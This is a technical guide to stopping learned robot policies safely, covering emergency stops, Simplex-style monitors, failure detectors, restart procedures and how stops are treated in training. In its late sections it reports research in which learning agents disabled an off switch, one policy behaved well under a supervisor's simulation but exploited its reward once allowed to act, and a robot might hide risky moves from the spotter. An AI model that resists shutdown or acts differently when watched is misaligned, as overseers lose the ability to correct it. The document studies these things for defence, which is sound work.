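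Padding protects both the robot and whatever it hits, and it works even when the power is off. The average force of an impact is the kinetic energy divided by the stopping distance. A body part with an effective mass of 5 kilograms moving at 3 metres a second has 22.5 joules of kinetic energy. Stopping it within 5 millimetres takes an average force of 4,500 newtons, but if soft foam compresses by 30 millimetres, the average falls to 750 newtons. Real foam stiffens as it compresses, so the peak force will be higher than the average.

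Padding traps heat from the motors and can limit how far a joint bends. It also adds weight, so a humanoid has to go back to the gantry, as it would after a change of tool. It can't prevent a heavy robot from pinning someone to the floor. Padding is still sensible for early tests because it doesn't need a correct prediction to work.

### The humanoid that kneels when a person appears

Agility's newest robot, Digit 5, can lower itself to avoid hitting someone, before anything has gone wrong. The company unveiled it in September 2026 and designed it to work near people without the barriers that earlier Digits had to stay behind. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the robot uses sensors and AI to detect people, and stops or sits if necessary to avoid a collision. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That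 Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which it drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. It can also stand still or move out of the way, depending on how the person approaches.

The main advantage of this protective stop is that the robot kneels while its balance controller is still working, so it has less far to fall if the power then fails. For a robot the size of a G1, kneeling low enough to halve the drop of its centre of mass would also halve the energy of a fall, from about 206 to 103 joules. A fall would also reach a smaller area.

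The sensors must detect a person early enough for the robot to finish kneeling before the person reaches it. Suppose detection takes 0.2 seconds and kneeling takes two. A person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 3.5 metres in that time. If the person comes round a blind corner two metres from the robot, they reach it after 1.25 seconds, when it is about halfway down and perhaps less stable than if it had stayed standing. A site can solve this by keeping the robot away from blind corners, or by mounting a sensor that detects people before they reach the corner.

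The promotional video shows that the robot can kneel, but it gives no failure rate. A buyer would need to know how often the robot fails to detect a person, how often it falls while kneeling, and whether it can kneel safely while carrying the 50-pound (23-kilogram) load that Agility advertises. Claims Journal still describes legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled machines.

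Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that FORT Robotics is supplying a safety pendant for stopping the robot. A person can use it if the robot's own sensors miss someone. A site testing the pendant should press the button while Digit is walking, while it is lifting and when it is halfway through kneeling, because it may be harder to stop safely in some of these states than in others.

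## Automatic triggers that stop a failing policy

A person needs about a second to notice that a robot is going wrong and press a button. A program can check the robot 50 times a second and stop it automatically, which also helps when one person supervises several robots. But it is hard to tell a failing policy from one that is only moving the robot oddly. A missed failure can hurt someone, and a false alarm can too if the robot is a humanoid.

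### A simple controller behind a complex one

Control engineers faced this problem before robots had learned policies. Their answer was the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to twenty years earlier. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine, and a simpler, trusted one stands ready to take over. The arrangement adds three parts to the complex controller:

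1. The monitor checks the machine's state, and often the next command, against safety conditions.
2. The switching rule decides which controller's commands reach the motors.
3. The fallback controller brings the machine to rest or keeps it out of danger. It can be slow and clumsy as long as it is dependable.

The broader name for such systems is run-time assurance. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that the monitor and fallback don't depend on the internals of the complex controller, so engineers needn't verify them again when that controller changes. This saves work each time engineers retrain a robot's policy, provided the robot's body, load and surroundings stay the same.

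Their main example is a system that keeps F-16 fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The human pilot was the complex controller, and the fallback was a single fixed manoeuvre that engineers could verify in advance.

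*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applied Simplex to mobile robots that follow a path. Simplex maintained safety when the researchers injected faults and when the complex controller was a network trained to copy demonstrations. The drawback is that the network may operate only where engineers have shown that the fallback works, and this region is small if their proof is cautious.

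The switching rule must also specify whether and when the policy regains control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two newer designs. A latched switch keeps the fallback in control until a release condition is met, such as a person's approval, while an unlatched switch returns control to the policy as soon as the alarm clears. An unlatched switch can flip back and forth many times a second if the policy keeps heading for the same limit. On a wheeled robot, this may only wear out the brakes, but on a humanoid every flip is another risky handover, so a latched switch is safer.

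### Switching while the fallback can still succeed

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that break no rule from the smaller set in which the machine can still avoid breaking one. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. The monitor has to switch while the robot is still in the smaller set. A wheeled robot heading straight for an obstacle stays in that set as long as it has room to brake.

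The robot in the stopping-distance example travels at 1.5 metres a second and needs 0.375 metres to brake to a stop. If it is 0.4 metres from a wall when the monitor checks, it passes the check. But if the monitor checks only ten times a second, the robot has just 0.25 metres left at the next check. The fallback then brakes as hard as it can, but the robot still hits the wall at almost 0.9 metres a second.

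*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a common remedy, which is to shrink the permitted region by the most the state can change in one time step. Here the switch has to happen at 0.525 metres, or earlier if the policy can make the robot speed up between checks.

Switching too early also causes problems. To find out how early was too early, the F-16 engineers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They found that pilots didn't regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. No simple formula gives that last moment for a humanoid, so the PRISM monitor had to learn it from simulated stops.

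### What each kind of trigger catches

| Trigger | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on speed, tilt or force | Any crossing of the limit, whatever the cause | Harmful movements within the limits, such as gently pushing a cup off a table |
| Predicted violation of a safe region | Dangers in the robot's model, before they happen | Anything the model leaves out, such as an undetected person or a wet floor |
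| Unfamiliar input | States far from the training data, even if the robot moves smoothly | Failures in familiar scenes |
| Disagreement among the policy's predictions | Jerky movement and constant changes of plan | A steady, confident mistake |
| Learned failure detector | Failures like those in its training examples | New kinds of failure |

Fixed limits are the easiest to test, but a limit on one measurement doesn't account for where the robot is heading. Suppose a humanoid has its centre of mass one metre above its ankles and a tilt limit of 8 degrees. If it leans 10 degrees but is swinging back at 30 degrees a second, the limit stops it even though it would come within 3 degrees of upright by itself. The limit doesn't trigger when the robot leans 5 degrees and is tipping outwards at the same speed, although it will lean about 18 degrees 0.3 seconds later. Force limits on an arm have a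 similar weakness, because they react only after contact.

A predictive trigger uses both position and speed. Engineers can calculate the safe region in advance, or the robot's computer can simulate the fallback at every check and confirm that the robot would come to rest without crossing a limit. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the advance calculation becomes impractical for complex machines, while the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. Simulation therefore works better for a wheeled base that stops in half a second than for a humanoid that takes five seconds to sit down.

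The other three triggers evaluate the policy itself. Much of the recent work on them concerns vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses one trigger for unfamiliar inputs and one for disagreement, and raises the alarm if either exceeds its threshold.

The first takes a list of numbers, *f*, that the network computes just before its output, and measures how far the list lies from its average in the training data, *μ*:

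score = (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)

The matrix Σ describes how much each number normally varies and how the numbers vary together. For a single number with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of 3.5 is three standard deviations from the mean and scores 3² = 9. This trigger worked well when the policy kept repeating a failed action or fell back on default movements that didn't fit the scene.

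Unfamiliarity alone is weak evidence of danger, though. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) notes that recent policies often get through brief unfamiliar moments, so it adds up the score over a sliding time window.

The disagreement trigger compares successive plans, which overlap because such a policy plans further ahead than it acts. If it plans 20 steps and the robot carries out 10, the other 10 overlap with the next plan. A large gap between the two plans over those steps suggests that the policy is wavering. Seligmann and colleagues divide the gap by the range of the planned movement, because an error of two centimetres matters more in slow, precise work. They also average it over time, because a single change of plan may be justified, but this delays the alarm. The trigger did best on tasks where a failing arm made rapid, jerky movements.

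Both triggers can miss a policy that confidently stops halfway or ignores its instruction, because its internal numbers and its plans may look normal.

### Three detectors on real arms

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained detectors only on successful runs, because nobody can list every way to fail. Their system, FAIL-Detect, treats anything sufficiently unlike a success as a failure. *SAFE* (2025) instead trains a small network on both successes and failures to recognize from a policy's internal numbers when a task is going wrong.

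| Study | Real-robot test | Result | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIL-Detect | Two-arm Franka station folding a towel and cleaning up a spill | Balanced accuracy of about 74% | Alarm usually before a successful run would have ended |
| *SAFE* | Franka arm, 13 tasks, 30 successes and 30 failures on each | At most 64 out of 100 on tasks left out of training | Adds less than 1 ms per decision |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Six tasks, two policies, about 80 runs each | 0.63 to 1.00 out of 1, depending on task and policy | Adds 1 to 3 ms per decision |

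The three scores measure different things. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failed runs that the detector flags and the share of successful runs that it does not flag. At 74 per cent, a detector might miss 26 of 100 failures and interrupt 26 of 100 successes. The figure is higher than an operator should expect, because it averages the best result among several scoring methods in each test, and an operator has to choose one method beforehand.

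The *SAFE* score is the percentage chance that a random failed run gets a higher failure score than a random successful one, so 50 is no better than guessing. In simulation, the detector reached 78 on unfamiliar tasks. *SAFE* suggests that failures in its real-world tasks may have been too varied to share a pattern. The third score averages precision, the share of alarms that are correct, over all thresholds.

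FAIL-Detect and SAFE both record the scores of successful runs and set a threshold that at most a chosen share of such runs, for example 5 per cent, should ever cross. This guarantee holds only if later runs resemble the recorded ones. When Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, or replaced a white or grey towel with a green one, most methods performed worse with the old thresholds, and some flagged nearly every run. The researchers suggest that some of the flagged successes were slow or jerky enough to count as failures. On unfamiliar tasks, SAFE exceeded its chosen false-alarm rate in three of five sets of tests.

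New thresholds for each setting helped, but they require successful runs in that setting. A team could record these runs during site acceptance, while the robot is still behind a barrier.

How people label the training runs affects when the alarm goes off. *SAFE* labels a whole run as a failure even if the arm worked well until it dropped the object. *FailureSpot* (2026) shows that a detector trained this way can raise the alarm too early or too late, and improves the timing by labelling each short stretch of movement. Meng and colleagues got fewer false alarms and earlier warnings from their fall predictor when they excluded the ambiguous moments between stable and falling from its training data.

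### Alarms that come too late

None of these scores shows whether an alarm comes early enough to be useful. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation with two vision-language-action policies. They saved the complete state of each run every 8 or 10 steps, then restarted the runs from those states many times to see which could still succeed.

One policy failed in 66 runs. Only 14 of those runs contained a saved state from which the policy had at least an even chance of success if it carried on, and the last such state typically came at step 44 of 220. In a scripted recovery, the arm pauses, releases any object it is holding and backs away before the policy resumes. With this recovery, 33 runs contained such a state, and the last one typically came at step 64. A simple monitor that raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for a while caught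 88 per cent of the failures, but at step 133 on average, later than both of those steps.

The scripted recovery can make results worse. With a deliberately weakened version of the policy, 43 of 51 failures were recoverable when the scripted recovery was used, compared with 50 without it. A team therefore has to test an alarm together with the response it triggers.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms a monitor can raise before it wastes more than it saves, if every alarm ends the run and someone resets the scene. They counted each reset as equal to ten typical successful runs. With failures in about 14 per cent of runs, even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would reach that limit if it interrupted about 3 per cent of the successful runs. The gripper monitor raises its alarms late, so its limit was only 1 per cent. It interrupted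 7.25 per cent, although the researchers had set its threshold for 5 per cent. A detector modelled on *SAFE*, also set for 5 per cent, interrupted 26.5 per cent on average.

Ending every run at step 168, without using any sensor, cost less than using the gripper monitor. When alarms triggered the scripted recovery instead of a reset, the extra cost of monitoring fell by a factor of 3 to 13, so it makes sense to try a mild response first on a robot arm when nobody is in danger.

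These losses include time and resets but not injuries. If a failure could mean that the arm hits someone, far more false alarms are acceptable. Every failed run also ran out of time, so a score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly. Anyone comparing detectors should check that each evaluation excludes this clue, as *SAFE* did by scoring the simulated runs of each task over equal lengths.

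### False alarms at 50 checks a second

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent sounds low, but a monitor makes many checks:

average time between false stops = 1 ÷ (checks per second × false-alarm rate) = 1 ÷ (50 × 0.001) = 20 seconds

A monitor that checks the policy 50 times a second and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of checks causes 180 false stops an hour. To cause only one in an eight-hour shift, it can raise at most one false alarm in 1.44 million checks.

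Requiring three alarms in a row, as with the fall predictor, delays a real stop by 40 milliseconds. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels 6 centimetres in that time. If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is one in a billion, so a false stop happens about once in 230 days.

Successive errors are seldom independent, because the robot hardly moves in 20 milliseconds. If a shadow on the floor triggers a false alarm at one check, it will probably still be there at the next. Suppose each false alarm has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. The alarms then come in bursts of five on average, and the same 0.1 per cent rate produces one burst every 100 seconds. About 64 per cent of the bursts last at least three checks.

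| Alarms needed for a stop | Added delay | False stops if errors are independent | False stops if errors come in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Every 20 seconds | Every 100 seconds |
| 3 in a row | 40 ms | Every 230 days | Every 156 seconds |
| 10 in a row | 180 ms | Practically never | Every 12 minutes |

Counting false stops during normal work shows which column applies. If there are none in 24 hours of work, the rule of three used for clean trials gives 95 per cent confidence that they happen less than once per eight-hour shift on average.

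During this count, the alarm must not trigger the robot's response. In *Standing Tall* (2025), a fall predictor ran on a real two-legged robot 40 times a second and gave an average predicted warning of 1.04 seconds. But a recovery controller took over at every alarm, so the researchers couldn't tell which alarms were false.

Thresholds like those of FAIL-Detect limit false alarms per run instead of per check, which avoids the problem of false alarms coming in bursts within a run. Even so, an arm that completes a task every 20 seconds and has false alarms in 5 per cent of its successful runs stops needlessly nine times an hour.

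Some newer methods limit the chance of any false alarm over a run of any length. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), the monitor works like a bet that the robot is unsafe. The stake starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it up or down after each reading. If the robot is safe, the stake doesn't grow on average, and an alarm set to go off when the stake reaches 100 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever doing so.

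But the guarantee depends on assumptions about the data. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) tried related detectors on real forecasting data, not on robots, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends reporting the number of alarms on clean data alongside any such guarantee.

People may tolerate fewer false alarms than any of these calculations suggest. While engineers were developing the F-16 system, one pilot said a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. The engineers accordingly ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third.

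### Can people's safety depend on a learned monitor?

The best argument for conventional monitors is that a learned monitor may fail when the policy does. A stop matters most when the policy encounters something outside its training. A monitor that reads the policy's internal numbers, or that learned from the same recordings, may also be outside its training then. An unfamiliar object such as a green towel can disrupt that kind of monitor but has no effect on a speed limit.

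No one can state a learned monitor's error rate in untested conditions. The detectors tested on real arms fail far more often than the 1 per cent that SIL 2 allows for functions that rarely have to act. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that systems built on learned perception should not have unconstrained authority over safety-critical behaviour, and that a verified controller should take over when their operation is no longer justified.

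A conventional monitor can check only conditions that engineers can write as explicit rules. Speed and force limits cannot detect that an arm is about to pour water over a live power strip. A conventional monitor misses every such case, so a learned monitor that catches three-quarters of them is a large improvement. Nor can anyone write an exact rule for whether a humanoid in mid-stride can still stop without falling.

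Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that even the fallback can be a neural network. They use checks made while the system runs instead of verifying the fallback in advance, and prove that neural networks controlling a group of simulated F-16s avoid collisions even though the networks sometimes issue unsafe commands. The proof assumes the checks are correct, so it supports using a learned fallback under a trusted monitor, but not trusting a learned monitor.

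For now, the case for conventional triggers is stronger wherever a missed alarm could injure someone. Seligmann and colleagues say that robots near people can't rely solely on their detector. A learned monitor is still worth adding if it can start a stop but can't cancel or delay one that a conventional trigger has started. The conventional protection then still works when the monitor misses a failure. A detector is also less likely to fail together with the policy if it doesn't use the policy's internal numbers. *RAFAIL* (2026), for example, tracks the relationships between the objects in a task, although it may depend on the same camera as the policy.

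A monitor that can trigger extra stops but not prevent any may still be harmful on a humanoid, because each false alarm risks a fall. Its alarm could first make the robot slow down and stand still, while only the conventional triggers cause harsher responses.

A team can check whether a learned monitor is performing a safety function by removing it from the risk assessment. If that leaves a hazard to people with no other protection, the robot needs a barrier, a lower speed or a conventional sensor before it works near anyone.

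## After a stop: reset, restart and what the robot learns from it

Once a robot has stopped, someone has to walk up to it, find out what happened and start it again. The robot may be lying on the floor or leaning on a table, and its policy may still be sending targets to motors that have no power. A careless restart can then cause a more violent movement than the one that prompted the stop.

### From the stop to the next start

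1. Make the area safe. Anyone trapped or hurt comes first. Otherwise, people stay back until someone has looked at how the robot is resting. Rainbow Robotics tells users of its quadruped to check the floor and the robot's posture, and to approach only from a safe direction.
2. Copy the logs off the robot, because a restart may overwrite them.
3. Find the cause while the button is still pressed.
4. Release the button.
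5. Reset the safety circuit.
6. Repeat the checks that the stop may have made invalid.
7. Start the robot with a separate, deliberate command, from a place with a view of the whole area.

Manufacturers disagree about whether users should address the cause of an emergency stop before or after resetting the robot. A safety manual for ABB's robots, reproduced in ManualsLib's *About emergency stops*, has users inspect the machine for the cause before they release the button. Rainbow Robotics has users release the button, make the robot stand, and then remove the cause before operating the robot again. ABB's order is safer for a robot with a learned policy. If a faulty motion sensor caused the stop, for example, Rainbow Robotics' order would have the robot make its first powered movement, standing up, with the fault still present.

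An emergency stop button should be released where it was pressed. Pilz's *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine* explains that operators can't do this from a control room for the machines they supervise. Someone therefore has to go to the spot where the danger was.

The checks to repeat depend on what happened:

| Event | What to repeat before a restart |
|---|---|
| Someone pressed the button by mistake and the robot kept its posture | Sensor health, clear space and the stop itself |
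| The robot fell or hit something | The same, plus a search for damage and a check of the joints' zero positions; a humanoid goes back to the gantry |
| People moved the robot or its limbs | Joint readings, the robot's position on its map and the path to its starting posture |
| The computer or motor drives lost power | All the file, gain and limit checks, because a drive may have reloaded old values |
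| The policy commanded a dangerous movement | No restart with that policy until the team can explain the movement |

OSHA warns that people hurrying to resume work can fail to notice where their colleagues are. It helps if someone who isn't behind schedule decides on the restart.

### Why a reset must not move the robot

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, requires a stop to stay in force until someone resets it by hand. Start commands must have no effect until then, and the reset itself must not start the machine. These rules protect the person releasing the button, who may be within the robot's reach and may be looking at the button. Boston Dynamics' Spot follows the same principle in software, where clearing the stop level allows the motors to be powered but does not turn them on.

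A reset that restores torque is especially dangerous with a learned policy. Suppose a humanoid's knee was following a target of 0.4 radians when someone pressed the emergency stop, and the robot then sank until the knee reached 1.6 radians. If the drive still holds the old target and a stiffness gain of 100 newton-metres per radian, it commands 120 newton-metres as soon as torque returns, which is the most the developer version of the G1 can produce at the knee.

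The safety controller can be configured in a way that breaks the rule. On PLCnext, an industrial control platform, a programmer can set the emergency-stop function either to restart automatically or to block a restart. To check the setting, an operator can press the button on a supported robot, release it, and wait to see whether anything moves. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety controls, also requires that a manual reset work only if all the safeguards are working, as quoted in the forum post *Manual reset function*.

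Two accidents in OSHA's manual show how a robot can move without anyone pressing start. In one, a tripped power switch made an arm strike the worker servicing it. OSHA lists faulty installation, a badly placed switch and missing lockout as possible causes. Lockout means disconnecting the power and padlocking the switch in the off position so that nobody else can turn it on.

In the other accident, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. The sensor then sent the signal the robot had been waiting for, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker. This kind of accident can happen in more ways with a robot that runs a learned policy. Wiping a camera lens, plugging in a network cable or moving a box out of view can supply the input that a paused policy was missing.

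An emergency stop wouldn't have been enough to protect either worker. ISO doesn't count it as a measure against unexpected start-up, because anyone can release the button. Before reaching into a robot, a person should support any limb that could drop and then lock out the power.

OSHA allows a robot in a monitored standstill to resume automatically if its sensors can confirm that nobody is in the protected space. This is sensible for a wheeled robot that pauses for pedestrians hundreds of times a day, but it is a poor rule after an emergency stop, a fall or a fault, because the robot may not be working properly even when the space is empty.

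### Clearing out the time before the stop

A policy's program can hold information that is no longer correct after a stop. The team should clear that information while the motors have no power.

Old readings in the history are the least visible problem. Suppose the last reading before the stop shows the trunk tilted by 20 degrees, and the next, taken after people set the robot upright, shows no tilt. The policy was trained on readings 0.02 seconds apart, so this pair corresponds to a rotation of 1,000 degrees a second, and the policy may command a violent correction. The program has to refill the history with fresh readings, as it does at the first handover. Some networks also carry an internal memory from step to step, which the program has to reset to its starting value.

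The program should also replace the old joint targets with the measured joint angles and set the commanded walking speed to zero. Otherwise, a robot that was walking when it stopped may start walking again.

Half-finished plans are mostly a problem on arms. The remaining steps were planned for a scene that may have changed, for instance because the cup fell or a rescuer pushed the table aside. A separate task planner can also be out of date if, for example, it still lists the cup as in the gripper. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six language models on website tasks and found that even capable ones often continued with stale assumptions after a user interrupted with a change. That experiment involved no robots, but a robot that uses a language model to plan could plausibly make the same mistake. It is safer to delete the plan, take new camera images and have the operator confirm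 the next task.

Finally, the robot's posture has probably changed. A conventional controller should return the robot to the policy's starting posture, along a path that someone has checked, before the policy takes over.

### Logs that can explain a stop

| Question | Entries the log needs |
|---|---|
| What triggered the stop? | The button, monitor or timeout, with the measured value and its threshold |
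| Did the policy command the movement? | Its inputs and raw outputs |
| Did the safety layer correct it? | The commands that left the safety layer |
| Did the motors follow? | Measured angles, speeds and torques |
| Which software was running? | Hashes of the policy and configuration, the firmware version and the safety checksum |
| How quickly did the robot stop? | The times of the button press, the loss of torque and the standstill |

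Many teams record only the final commands, so they can't tell whether a bad target came from the policy or from a fault later in the control pipeline. Raw sensor readings alongside video might have shown whether faulty feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor caused the robot's kick in Shaoxing.

All log entries need timestamps from the same clock. If the policy computer's clock and the safety controller's clock differ by 0.2 seconds, an event can appear ten policy steps away from its cause.

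The log is small enough that nothing needs to be left out to save storage. For a G1 policy with 154 inputs and 29 outputs, plus 29 corrected targets and 29 measured torques, it holds 241 numbers per step. At four bytes each and 50 steps a second, that is about 174 megabytes an hour. A torque spike can start and end between two log entries, so the motor drives should also keep about the last 30 seconds of their data at full rate and save it when a stop occurs.

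### Testing a stop before anyone needs it

If a fault in the stop circuit appears at a random moment between two tests, it stays hidden for half the interval on average, which gives a simple estimate:

chance that the stop fails when needed ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The table assumes a circuit that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous operation.

| Time between tests | Chance that the stop fails when needed |
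|---|---|
| One year | 4.4% |
| One month | 0.37% |
| One week | 0.08% |
| One day | 0.01% |

OSHA gives no test interval and refers users to the American robot safety standard, ANSI/RIA R15.06. For most robots, it seems reasonable to press every emergency-stop button at the start of each working day, and to test a full stop under load once a month and after any change to the brakes, tool, floor or software.

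The estimate covers only faults that the test can reveal. A daily press with the robot at rest tests the button, the wiring and the relay, but it can miss a weak brake. Suppose an arm's worn shoulder brake can hold only 60 newton-metres. The empty arm needs 35, so the brake passes every test. With a 5-kilogram part held 0.8 metres from the joint, the load rises to 74 newton-metres and the arm drops. Similarly, if a wheeled base's brakes exert a fixed force, doubling its total mass doubles the braking distance, from 0.375 to 0.75 metres in the earlier example.

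Testing a humanoid under load may show that it can't kneel while holding a box, or that the relay cuts torque before the robot has finished kneeling.

The tester should measure the time from pressing the stop button to the start of braking, the time and distance to standstill, and any drift afterwards. The trend matters more than a single result. If the stopping distance grows from 0.38 to 0.41 and then 0.46 metres over three months, the brakes need attention even if the limit is 0.5 metres. OSHA recommends keeping these records so that inspectors can consult them.

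Rainbow Robotics warns that repeatedly pressing the emergency stop without need can add risk on legged robots, because the robot loses controlled stability each time. The daily test can be done with the robot sitting or hanging, and the monthly one with a slack rope. In an emergency, however, nobody should have to consider whether the robot will fall before pressing the stop. ISO requires a design in which the decision to press doesn't depend on thinking through the effects. If operators hesitate because a press usually breaks the robot, the stop needs a better design.

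### When a stop becomes training data

Most robots at work run a fixed policy, so they learn from a stop only when a team uses the recordings to train the next version. Other robots learn while they operate. In both cases, someone has to decide how the training data should represent a stop.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for completing route A and 6 for completing route B. People stop it half the time on route A, perhaps because they need the corridor. If the software records each stop as the end of the run with a reward of zero, route A averages 5 and the robot learns to take route B. If the software leaves the stops out of the update, route A keeps its value of 10.

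*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses a similar example, in which people carry a robot indoors whenever it rains. Orseau and Armstrong worried less about the lost work than about what the incentive could lead the robot to do. A robot that loses reward whenever someone stops it has a reason to prevent stops, for example by disabling the button. If stops raised its reward, it would have a reason to provoke them.

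Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the robot's surroundings. For a history *h* and an action *a*, the robot follows:

π′(*a* | *h*) = θ*I*(*h*) × π_stop(*a* | *h*) + (1 − θ*I*(*h*)) × π(*a* | *h*)

Here π is the learning policy, and π_stop is the behaviour during an interruption, such as standing still. *I*(*h*) indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θ caps the probability that the interruption takes effect. Learning is safely interruptible if π approaches the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted again.

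Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action from its reward plus the value of the best next action. Halfway along route A, the best next action is to carry on, which is worth 10, so the estimate stays at 10 even if someone then stops the robot. Sarsa, a related method, uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next, which is 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, so its estimate falls to 5. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They make Sarsa safely interruptible by using the action the policy would have chosen without the interruption.

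This protection is easy to lose in software. If a program records a stop as the end of the run, there is no next action, and Q-learning also arrives at 5.

### Conditions that a real robot breaks

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, and a robot that tries every action in every state infinitely often. A humanoid has a continuous range of postures and may break in its first bad fall. The result also describes only what happens in the limit of unlimited experience.

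The cap θ is the hardest condition to accept. It has to start below 1 and rise slowly, so that the robot sometimes gets past the point where people usually stop it. One permitted schedule is θ = 1 − 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of visits to a state. After 100 visits, the robot would ignore one button press in ten, and after 10,000 visits one in a hundred. No one should build an emergency stop that ignores presses, and a robot whose stop always works is no less safe. But that robot may never learn what happens past the point where it is stopped, and the guarantee no longer applies.

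Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether the result extends to policy search, which adjusts a policy directly instead of first estimating the value of each action. Many walking robots learn with methods descended from policy search. Planned interruptions, such as a nightly shutdown, are another open problem, because the robot should prepare for them by putting down what it is carrying.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) later extended the question to several agents learning together, and noted that making policies interruptible can change the joint policy they learn. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, widened it to any case in which the executed action differs from the chosen one, including when a safety layer shortens a command.

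Langlois and Everitt compared four learning methods in small simulated worlds. In a test where an off switch could halt the agent, ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary method learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and a version of Sarsa like the repaired one did not. In another test, a supervisor simulated each policy before allowing it to act. The evolutionary method produced a policy that behaved well in the supervisor's simulation but exploited a flaw in the reward once it was allowed to act.

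### The case for counting a stop against the robot

The same experiments also show a drawback of ignoring the off switch. A method that ignores changes to the agent's actions also ignores damage to the agent. In a third test environment, drinking a bottle of whisky earned a small reward but made the agent's later moves erratic. Agents trained with the two methods that had ignored the off switch drank the whisky, while agents trained with the two methods that had disabled it did not.

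Leaving out stops can also hide danger to people. Suppose people stop the robot on route A only when the floor is wet, and each of those runs would otherwise have ended in a fall scored at -10. Without stops, route A would average zero, which is worse than route B. If the team deletes the interrupted runs, only the dry ones remain and route A appears to be worth 10. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias.

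The disagreement is about whether the reward is complete. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has designed a correct reward function. If it includes a penalty for hitting someone, the robot doesn't need to learn anything from a stop. But most rewards for walking or grasping don't account for bystanders, and then the spotter's decision to press the button may be the only sign in the data that a movement was dangerous.

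It therefore makes sense to record a reason for every stop. Stops for danger or failure should count against the movements that led to them, while false alarms and stops for convenience should not. But a robot penalised for stops may learn to avoid the spotter instead of the danger, for instance by swinging its arm fast only when nobody is in view. Penalising the hazard itself, such as high speed near a person, avoids this because the penalty applies whether or not anyone is watching. In any case, the policy should have no control over the wired stop.

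### Training on human takeovers

Recent methods mostly learn from takeovers, in which a person steers the robot out of trouble and then hands back control. A takeover shows what to do instead, whereas an emergency stop shows only that something was wrong shortly before.

Sirius, an early approach, gave no weight to the steps just before a takeover when training the next policy. *RLIF* (2023) instead derived its reward from the person's decision to intervene, so it didn't need a hand-written reward or an expert who made ideal corrections.

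Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, combine a penalty with imitation. They freeze a policy trained on 20 demonstrations and train a second network that adds small corrections to its commands. When a person takes over, the steps before it lose reward:

new reward = old reward − λρ^*i*

Here *i* counts backwards from the last step before the takeover, starting at 0. With λ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, for example, the penalty is 0.2 for the last step, 0.1 for the one before it and 0.05 for the one before that. Earlier steps get a smaller penalty because they are less likely to have caused the takeover. The penalty applies only to the first few takeovers in each run, so that it can't outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

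After ten minutes of practice on five tasks with a real UR5 arm, such as inserting pegs and routing a cable, the method outperformed the alternatives, including one that learned the whole policy with human help. Imitating the person's corrections was critical, while the penalty mainly made training more efficient. An emergency stop supplies only the penalty, so the robot will probably learn less from it than from a correction.

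In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise a simulated robot in three tasks. They found that people tended to step in when progress stalled, not when a single action was bad, and that the corrections were often worse than what the robot eventually learned. A takeover prompted by stalled progress is weak evidence of danger, which is another reason to record why a takeover happened.

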